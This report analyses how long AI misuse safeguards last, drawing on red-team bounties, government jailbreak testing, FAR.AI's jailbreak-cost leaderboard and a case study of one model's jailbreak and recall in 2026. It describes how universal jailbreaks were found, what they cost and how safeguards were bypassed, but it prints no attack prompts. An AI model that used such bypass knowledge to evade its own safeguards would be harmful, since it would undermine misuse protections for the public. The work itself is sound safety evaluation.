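# How Long Will an AI Safeguard Hold? What Developers and Vendors Claim, and What a Calibrated Claim Would Say

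## What a claim about a safeguard's lifetime has to contain

AI developers sell access to models that can write software, answer questions in biology and chemistry, and work through long tasks on their own. These abilities can also help someone break into a computer network or work towards a weapon, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent misuse. When developers publish claims about how good these safeguards are, they usually report how much testing a safeguard survived. They seldom state how long it should keep working, against whom, or with what probability.

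Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Monitoring means searching usage records for signs of misuse, so that the developer can close an account or call the police. Access limits, such as identity checks, restrict who can use the model. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. Developers usually combine several safeguards because each sometimes fails.

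*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a 2025 guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also has a category called maintenance safeguards, for measures that keep the other safeguards working over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that uses two of them. The developer pays outsiders for working attacks, and every 24 hours it retrains its model and classifiers on the attacks it has learned about.

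### Jailbreaks, attackers and uplift

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works only for one behaviour or in limited circumstances. A universal jailbreak lets a user work with the model on a whole class of harmful tasks as if it had no safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because a single discovery works for every later request in that class. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the model Claude Fable 5, adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests within that margin.

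Testers define "universal jailbreak" differently. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure that anyone can apply to any question to get the answer an unrestricted model would have given. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of leading models by the testing organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in one domain, such as explosives or hacking. A technique that worked on 80% of requests in one domain would meet FAR.AI's definition but not Clymer and colleagues'. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and mean different things.

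Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a safeguard to learn how strong it is. Its results mean little without a threat model, which describes the skill, money, time, access and aim of the people the safeguard must stop. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A safeguard that stops this novice may do very little against a state laboratory.

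Then there is uplift, meaning what an attacker gains from the model beyond what other available tools already give. Clymer and colleagues turn it into a number. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* the expected damage of a successful one. Let *f(t)* describe how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The yearly risk is then

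R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer works this out once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift. The calculation counts the safeguard as lost time. If an attacker needs *r* answers and could get *Q* a day from an unguarded model, the work takes *r/Q + E(r)* days with the safeguard, where *E(r)* is the number of days spent getting past it. An attacker who loses 50 days this way has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 10 with an unguarded model.

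### Effort and calendar time

*E(r)* is the attacker effort, in skilled hours or money, needed to break a safeguard. Red teams measure effort because it is what they can measure, but a government or hospital wants to know the calendar lifetime, which is the time from deployment until the safeguard no longer does what its developer claimed. Readers can easily mistake an effort figure for a lifetime.

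UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes attacks by its testers on the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak against the earlier system and more than 7 hours against the later one. That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, in one of the domains that developers defend most heavily. But 7 hours is one long working day for one expert, and the figure doesn't show whether the safeguard would last a week or a year in public use.

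A safeguard's expected lifetime is the effort needed to break it divided by the effort attackers apply per day. Red-teaming measures only the first of these. Suppose a safeguard takes an average of 100 hours of skilled work to break. A hobbyist who spends five hours a week on it will need about 20 weeks. If fifty people each spend two hours on the same safeguard one Saturday, they can expect to break it by that evening.

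This safeguard's break rate, the expected number of successful breaks per hour of attacker effort, is 0.01. The 100 hours is an average, so the break may come at hour 5 or at hour 300. The Saturday sum also assumes that the fifty do not all try the same things, since their hours would not add up if they did. An hour is also a rough unit of effort. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, an earlier study of ordinary computer systems, treats effort as a combination of the attacker's education, skill and experience, the available resources, computing time and working hours.

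How long a safeguard lasts depends partly on how many people are looking for ways around it, even if most of them are harmless. Clymer and colleagues point out that far more people can look after release than before it, and that people with no wish to hurt anyone may find a universal jailbreak and share it. The novice in the threat model then doesn't need to search for one, and *E(r)* in the uplift model falls towards zero for everybody at once.

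Harm need not follow immediately after a safeguard fails. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the yearly risk crossed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because a novice's project is slow. They therefore give their hypothetical developer one month to repair the safeguard or restrict access. They call the month arbitrary and concede that it would be too long for a harm an attacker can cause in days.

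### Five ways a safeguard ends

Most red-teaming looks for a break, which is only one of the five ways a safeguard can stop doing what its developer claimed.

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Later results are more mixed. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they left the more powerful and expensive class of attacks for later editions.

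Attackers' tools can also improve while a safeguard stays the same. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation replaces scarce expert hours with computing time, so a figure in expert hours from January may already be out of date. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted some evidence that getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

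Sometimes a safeguard ends because the developer replaces it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Two months later, the company replaced that classifier with a narrower one that cut these diversions by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on dangerous and dual-use research, and most of what it newly let through was probably harmless. Even so, a claim about the June classifier stopped applying in August, and hours spent red-teaming the old version cannot be counted toward the new one without further tests.

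In other cases the safeguard never covered the route that an attacker takes. UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, although they resisted others of the same type. It also warns that customers may reach a model through interfaces that lack some of the protections. Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic lists fraud without malware among the activities that its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 don't act on, and adds that separate classifiers cover some of the listed activities. A safeguard's lifetime is zero for any route it never covered, however long the gap goes unnoticed.

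Finally, the protected capability may become available elsewhere, so it no longer matters whether the safeguard holds. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, would have counted as severe. The same jailbreak today scores zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

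Open-weight models move the baseline fastest. Anyone can download their parameters, so their developers can't patch or recall them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag varies. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed the new Chinese model significantly below the latest closed ones.

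The policy writer Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reproducing any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Restrictions therefore give society a limited time to prepare, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". If she is right, strengthening a safeguard cannot extend its useful life beyond the point when an unguarded model with the same capability appears. If such a model will appear in six months, a safeguard that could hold for five years gives little more protection against misuse of that capability than one that holds for six months.

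### From "robust" to a claim that anyone can check

Weather forecasters have long stated probabilities and counted how often they were right. Under the usual definition, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events he rates at 30% happen in the long run. Likewise, about 80% of the safeguard claims that a calibrated developer makes at 80% come true.

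Calling a safeguard "robust" gives readers nothing to measure, and no event would prove the claim false, because after a break the developer can reply that the safeguard is still robust compared with others, or against ordinary users. "No universal jailbreak found" is better because it reports a fact, but only about the past. When Anthropic wrote on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the statement was true that day and would have remained so if someone had found one on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. Timm and colleagues get more out of the same kind of result. When they find no jailbreak, they publish a lower bound on what an attacker using their method would probably have to spend. That bound is useful, though it is again a measure of effort.

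A developer might instead claim, "There is an 80% chance that nobody will demonstrate a universal jailbreak by 31 December." On 1 January, anyone could check whether the claim came true. A single result proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% claims fail one time in five. But if only eleven of twenty such claims came true, the developer was almost certainly overconfident.

A durability statement is a public claim that a named safeguard will hold against a named threat model until a stated date, with a probability. Outsiders can check it if it has five parts:

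- Outcome: the event that must not happen, in terms that a third party could test. If this is a universal jailbreak, the claim needs a definition and a pass mark. If it is uplift, the claim needs a list of the other tools that count as the baseline.
- Adversary: the attackers' skill, money, time, access and aim, and also their number, since the hobbyist and the Saturday crowd face the same safeguard.
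- Conditions: the model, the interface and the version of the safeguard, together with any upkeep that the developer promises. A rule for what happens to the claim if the developer swaps the classifier halfway through belongs here.
- Period: a first and a last day.
- Probability: a number for the chance that the outcome stays away throughout.

Most of these parts have been in the computer security literature for decades. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) complained that the security levels of the day reflected at best how extensive a system's safeguards were. They wanted to measure how far a system could be expected to stay free of breaches under particular conditions, including attack. In *On measurement of operational security*, Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues suggested stating the probability that a system completes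 a given "mission" without a breach. For AI, UK AISI recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume, and that they reassess regularly, because a safeguard that suffices at launch may not later.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has four of the five parts. Its outcome is expected harm above a set threshold, and its adversary is a novice with less than $30,000. The conditions include continuous red-teaming and prompt repair, and the forecast runs one month ahead. It lacks a probability that the forecast is right. Instead, Clymer and colleagues choose assumptions that should overstate the risk, while warning that the inputs are highly uncertain and that too much caution would raise false alarms. A regulator who knows only that an estimate is conservative cannot tell whether to expect it to fail one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

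## Hours and dollars needed to break a safeguard

### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published test results for several generations of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, which show what goes into a figure for the effort needed to break a safeguard. To train the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with, and has a language model generate large numbers of example requests and answers under those rules. The first generation had two classifiers trained on these examples. One checked requests, and the other checked each answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway through.

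Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to test a prototype safeguard through HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. About 183 people actively took part over two months and submitted 113 reports, none of which counted as a success on all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

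Anthropic summarized this as more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but nobody had timed those hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs, counting the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, and adjusted the result with a survey of participants' own hour counts. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate.

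The prototype was also too strict to release, since it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error that let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. They blamed the deployment and did not count the report. Excluding it is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a claim about a product has to account for bugs anywhere in the product.

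*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, in which participants tried to get past its safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

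Anthropic put the effort at about 3,700 hours, but counted only the 339 people who passed at least one question. All 13,960 people who tried the demo spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The rate was therefore one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours if only the first group counts, or one per more than 10,000 hours if everyone does. Conditions also favoured the attackers, because an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally, it would repair a weakness or investigate users who kept triggering the filter.

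*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four designs tested in similar bounty programmes. The main change was to replace separate checks of the request and the answer with one classifier that reads both together. Later designs first run a check that uses little compute, then send only suspicious traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. The paper classes a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

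| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | 0 |

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" and the lowest rate of successful attacks of anything the company had tested.

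Both statements fit the table, but the test was small. The previous generation had yielded four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, so a production version no better than its predecessor would have had about a one-in-three chance of yielding none. The wider count of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence of progress, because at the old rate a test of this size would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also raised the top reward to $35,000 and given testers sample questions with their marking schemes, which probably made each attempt more dangerous.

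The two-stage version is a more direct warning. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in nearly three times as many attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which announced the automated technique of February 2026, lists Constitutional Classifiers among the defences the technique defeated.

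### How long government testers need

The UK AI Security Institute times its own specialists, which gives a figure closer to a professional's working hours than a bounty does. But the two times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 10 minutes for the earlier system and 7 hours for the later one, measure different kinds of work. The tester of the earlier system only had to find and apply a public attack, while the tester of the later one had to invent an attack, which accounts for part of the fortyfold difference. If someone published the newer jailbreak and the developer did not fix the weakness, a tester might also break the later system in 10 minutes.

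The improvement is also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk, Xander Davies, who works on the institute's tests, says that his team took about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break its safeguards against other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says that his team is working on better ones.

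These gaps reflect where developers spend money. The UK AI Security Institute found that some classifiers cover only one category of misuse and leave the rest to weaker protections. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying customers. A model's general ability hardly matters. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A developer therefore can't assume that next year's smarter model will be harder to break, and a customer can't apply a figure for biological misuse to fraud or hacking.

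The institute broke the safeguards of every system it tested, so each test gave a measure of how long that took. These times are for experts, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one that took 7 hours.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 measures effort in dollars. For it, Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources. These techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 random attacks from this pool, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 expert-guided ones. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

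The testers worked in stages because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it did so again, on the full 72. The 75% pass mark for a universal jailbreak applied to this last stage.

| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost in the random search |
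|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | floor of about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | floor of about $14,000 |

The difference between models is the firmest result here, because all four faced the same attacks within a few weeks and their ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their cost assumptions. They also found that a newer version is not necessarily safer overall. Expert guidance produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

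The dollar amounts are less reliable because they depend on which expenses are counted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports an average cost of $24 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, calculated by dividing the money spent on testing by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated that, for the same model and domain, one attacker would spend $206 to find a single jailbreak and confirm that it worked reliably. An attacker who skipped the quick first check and tested every candidate in full would spend $954. All three figures include only the fees for using the model, not the red-teamer's wages or the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which the attacker is assumed to have.

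The announcement also presents $58 as the price of an attack that worked across every domain tested, which overstates the result. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the tests found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

Even a result of zero depends on how the answers were graded. Three automated graders judged each answer, and a human check of a sample found that they had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses cannot be quite that even, since ten biology jailbreaks did reach the bar on Grok 4.3. This is less of a concern for Claude and GPT, because human reviewers looked at 100 answers each from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found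 no successes that the graders had missed.

### What a test without a break can support

Suppose red-teamers work for *T* hours and break nothing. If the break rate is a constant *λ* per hour, the chance of such a clean test is e^(−λT). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

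After 1,000 hours of attack without a break, the upper bound on the break rate is 0.003 per hour, or one break every 333 hours. At that rate, the safeguard's median life is ln 2 / 0.003 = 231 hours of attack, so it has an even chance of breaking within that time. Attackers who together put in 50 skilled hours a day would reach 231 hours in 4.6 days.

A safeguard that survived 1,000 hours of expert attack might still last less than a working week. The true break rate could be far lower than this pessimistic estimate assumes, or even zero, and a clean test cannot show which. A middle estimate uses the break rate that gives a 50% chance of a clean test, which is ln 2 / *T* for a test of *T* hours. The median life then equals the length of the test, so 1,000 clean hours suggest about 1,000 more, or 20 days at 50 hours of attack a day. The pessimistic estimate is always a little under a quarter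 of the middle one.

The figure of 50 hours a day is illustrative. In Anthropic's public challenge, which offered prizes of up to $20,000, the 339 people who passed at least one question together spent about 530 hours a day. The table applies the pessimistic bound at both rates.

| Test without a universal jailbreak | Clean hours | Highest break rate not ruled out, per hour | Median life at that rate | At 50 hours a day | At 530 hours a day |
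|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1,000 | 0.0030 | 231 hours | 4.6 days | 10 hours |
| Production classifiers, 2026 | 1,736 | 0.0017 | 401 hours | 8 days | 18 hours |
| Prototype, 2025 (central estimate) | 4,720 | 0.0006 | 1,091 hours | 22 days | 2 days |

The public challenge offers a rough check on the last row, since its questions and rules differed from those of the prototype test. Under as much attack as the challenge drew, the prototype's clean record could not rule out a median life of two days, and the challenge's classifiers held for five. Anyone who expected the safeguard to last months under those conditions because of the prototype's thousands of clean hours would have been badly wrong.

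If red-teamers spend 1,000 hours on a safeguard without breaking it, the upper bound on its break rate gives it an 80% chance of surviving only 74 attacker hours, about a day and a half at 50 hours a day. Supporting an 80% claim for six months at that pace, again using the upper bound, would take about 120,000 hours of red-teaming without a successful attack, or roughly 60 people working full time for a year. Developers who want to promise months therefore need other grounds for confidence, such as limits on who can attack or a record of past claims that held.

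FAR.AI calculates its floor for the two strongest models the same way, but counts attack combinations instead of hours. If a thousand randomly chosen combinations all fail, up to about three in every thousand could still work, so an attacker might have to try about 330 on average before finding one. Timm and colleagues convert this into $14,200 and say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. Strictly, the calculation sets a floor for the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who stopped after spending half that would still have about a 39% chance of success.

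The floor also depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random combinations without success, its formula would have given a floor about ten times as high for the same safeguard. This is why the floor is $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the biology safeguards of the two weaker models. The shared figure does not mean that these safeguards are equally strong.

Tests that end in a break also leave plenty of doubt. If breaks occur at a constant rate, a single break after 7 hours is compatible with an average time to break of anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. UK AISI's comparison gives firmer evidence, since two equally strong safeguards would produce a gap as large as 10 minutes against 7 hours, with the newer system lasting longer, only about one time in forty. The newer system was very probably harder to break, but with one measurement of each, how much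 harder is a guess.

### When the assumptions fail

The 3/*T* bound assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the testers. In FAR.AI's data, 77% of the expert's combinations produced a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a twelvefold difference. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference was about twenty-sixfold. If attackers achieved twelve times as much per hour as the testers, the 231 hours in the worked example would fall to 19. Less skilled attackers would need longer. Of the 13,960 people who tried Anthropic's public demo, only 339 passed at least one question. A safeguard meant to stop novices could last well beyond the estimate, at least until an expert publishes a way to break it.

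The break rate also may not be constant. Some attacks take one person a long time to develop, and many people working briefly can't replace that work. The 183 active testers of Anthropic's prototype spent about 26 hours each on average. In the later tests, the only universal jailbreak against the design that read requests and answers together took one person 100 hours to find. A test in which everyone stops after 26 hours would miss such an attack, no matter how many people took part.

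The public challenge shows a similar pattern, with all four complete successes coming in the last two days of seven. If successes were equally likely on any day, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The delay may be because participants had to work through eight levels and Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day. But attacks on a real product might also start slowly and then speed up for the same kinds of reasons. If they do, a first week without a break would be only weak evidence that a safeguard will hold through its second month.

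Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies times until death or failure, can test for changes like this. It has a standard way to include cases that had not failed when the study ended, called censored cases. Topol (2026) applied it to jailbreaks in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts, covering misinformation, illegal activities and general harm, to three small models, repeating each prompt word for word until the model complied or ten attempts had failed.

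The calculation multiplies the safeguard's chances of holding on each try. If 6 of 60 prompts succeed on the first try, the safeguard has held against 90%. If 3 of the remaining 54 succeed on the second, that share falls to 0.9 × 51/54, or 85%. After ten tries, 93% of the prompts had still failed against Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and 90% against Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, but only 48% against Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The break rate per try fell over time for Phi-3 Mini and stayed roughly constant for the other two.

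Differences between prompts could explain the early successes against Phi-3 Mini more simply than Topol's reading, in which they mark a window when the model's safeguards weaken. He describes attacks that repeat a single message exactly. If each try begins a new conversation, earlier tries cannot affect later ones, and any given prompt has the same chance of success every time. The overall success rate still falls, even if Phi-3 Mini never changes, because the easy prompts succeed early and leave the hard ones behind. Something similar could happen in a bounty, where the obvious ideas run out first and the safeguard looks safer in the later hours than in the early ones.

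The study is too small to show how break rates behave in general. The "constant" rates are based on six successful prompts for Llama and four for Qwen. The automated judge agreed with human labels on only 76.5% of a separate set of test cases. The three models ran on a laptop. Repeating a prompt ten times is also very different from changing tactics for a month, as a skilled attacker could.

But the method would suit larger tests. Cunningham and colleagues report an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak, but that average includes only the people who found one, not those who worked longer and gave up. If a developer published how long each tester worked and whether they succeeded, others could estimate the whole curve, including whether the risk rises after the first 50 or 100 hours.

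Even the hours are hard to add up. The production classifiers faced 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. Few people can think of a new approach that quickly, so many of these attempts were probably small variations or came from scripts. A developer learns much less from a thousand variations on a failed idea than from a thousand different ideas. When Timm and colleagues price successful jailbreaks, they correct for this by discounting those that share most of their techniques. It would make sense to discount failed attempts in the same way.

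Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that tests usually give every attack method the same number of queries, even though the computation each method uses can vary by orders of magnitude. They propose measuring an attack's total computation instead. That would make automated attacks easier to compare, but it leaves out the weeks a person may have spent designing one.

Automation is the biggest threat to the accuracy of a forecast in days. The worked example limits attackers to 50 skilled hours a day because skilled people are scarce and can't work around the clock. Software can run on many machines at once, so its limit is money or the number of accounts the developer fails to close. The clean bounty on the two-stage classifiers did not cover this kind of attack, and FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a model's responses. Using either result to estimate a safeguard's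 lifetime would require a separate test with the strongest automated tools, reported in dollars and days.

Finally, the bound covers only the time to the first break. The developer of a hosted model can then repair it, which limits how long the break matters but doesn't delay it. At the pessimistic rate of one break per 333 hours, with attackers working a combined 50 hours a day, a new break arrives on average 6.7 days after the last repair. If the developer needs two days to notice and fix each one, the safeguard is open about 23% of the time. Faster detection and repair could reduce that share without making the classifier harder to break, and closing suspicious accounts could also slow the attackers.

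Each repair creates a new version of the safeguard, so hours of testing without a break on the old version no longer count in full. A developer that updates its classifiers every few weeks may never collect 1,000 such hours on any one version. For such a product, it is more useful to record how often breaks occurred and how long each one went unfixed.

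## Claude Fable 5: a safeguard claim tested in public, June to August 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted who could use it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. During those three weeks, hackers, a partner company, security experts and officials argued in public about whether the model's safeguards worked. The case therefore shows in unusual detail what can happen to a safeguard claim after launch.

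Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected organisations. The two products differ in their safeguards. Classifiers on Fable 5 screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities into a competing one). At launch, they passed such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claims about Fable 5's safeguards are therefore largely about how well Anthropic can keep the most dangerous abilities of Mythos 5 from the general public.

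### What Anthropic claimed on 9 June

In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". An external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Outside red-teaming firms had found none on long tasks either, although UK AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone used them at scale.

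| Part of a checkable claim | What the launch post gave | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak, with a definition in a footnote | Half: no pass mark |
| Adversary | "Malicious actors", some with money to gain from cyberattacks | Missing: no skill, budget or number |
| Conditions | The areas the classifiers cover, and 30 days of stored traffic for monitoring | Half: no rule for what happens when a classifier changes |
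| Period | Hours of testing before launch | Missing |
| Probability | "Likely impossible" to prevent every universal jailbreak | Missing |

In the footnote, Anthropic did not state how many tasks a method must succeed on, or how often, to count as universal.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* went further and said that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. The company added that it had stated this clearly at launch, but its launch post had said only that nobody could rule them out. The June statement is at least a forecast, but it can't turn out wrong because it gives no date. It would be consistent with a universal jailbreak in July or with ten years without one.

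UK AISI's progress may be the most informative item in the launch post, because the institute had broken every system it tested up to December 2025. The 1,000 hours without a break are consistent with a break rate as high as one in 333 hours, and partial success by experts in a short session is a reason to take the pessimistic end of that range seriously. Anthropic did not publish how many hours the institute had spent or how far it had got. The 12 June statement listed UK AISI among the testers and reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, but it did not mention the institute's progress.

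If the aim is to make jailbreaks slow and costly, success depends on whether Anthropic's monitoring can catch an attacker in time. The launch post gave no figures for how long an attacker takes to find and use a jailbreak or how long Anthropic takes to notice and stop it, so a reader can't judge whether it is likely to.

### Three days on the market

Within two days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a break, announcing on X that they had "liberated" the model and posting screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained general information already available in public sources. It also said that getting past the model's own refusals leaves the separate classifiers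 in place. Schneier (2026) concluded the opposite in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

Part of this disagreement is about which safeguard counts. Refusal training is also a safeguard, and Pliny seems to have got past it on some topics. The launch post doesn't list psychological manipulation among the areas the new classifiers cover, so refusals may have been the main obstacle there. But Anthropic had said its testers had not found a universal jailbreak, and a handful of screenshots on scattered subjects doesn't show one. Outsiders also had no good way to check which model wrote which answer, since Anthropic holds the usage records.

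Counts of jailbreaks also depend on definitions. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security vendor 0DIN worked against Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. Before launch, one of Anthropic's partners had tried 30 public techniques and got no harmful answers. The partner counted only harmful cybersecurity requests made in a single message, so a technique could fail its test and still work on another subject or over a longer conversation. Both results suggest that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but the partner's result alone would lead a reader to expect few or no jailbreaks to work on the first day.

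Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, made the finding that led to the recall. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Amazon's concern centred on these "proofs of concept", which security teams often use to understand and repair flaws.

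At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

### The case for and against the recall

Anthropic tested whether the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers anything new. At the end of June, it reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak did bypass the safeguard but gave the researchers almost no capability beyond what other models already offered.

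Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic sent her the report. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

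Defenders find, fix and test flaws in this way every day, so Moussouris argued that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. She also expected many other models, including open-weight ones, to match Fable 5 within months, and export controls would not apply to the foreign models among them.

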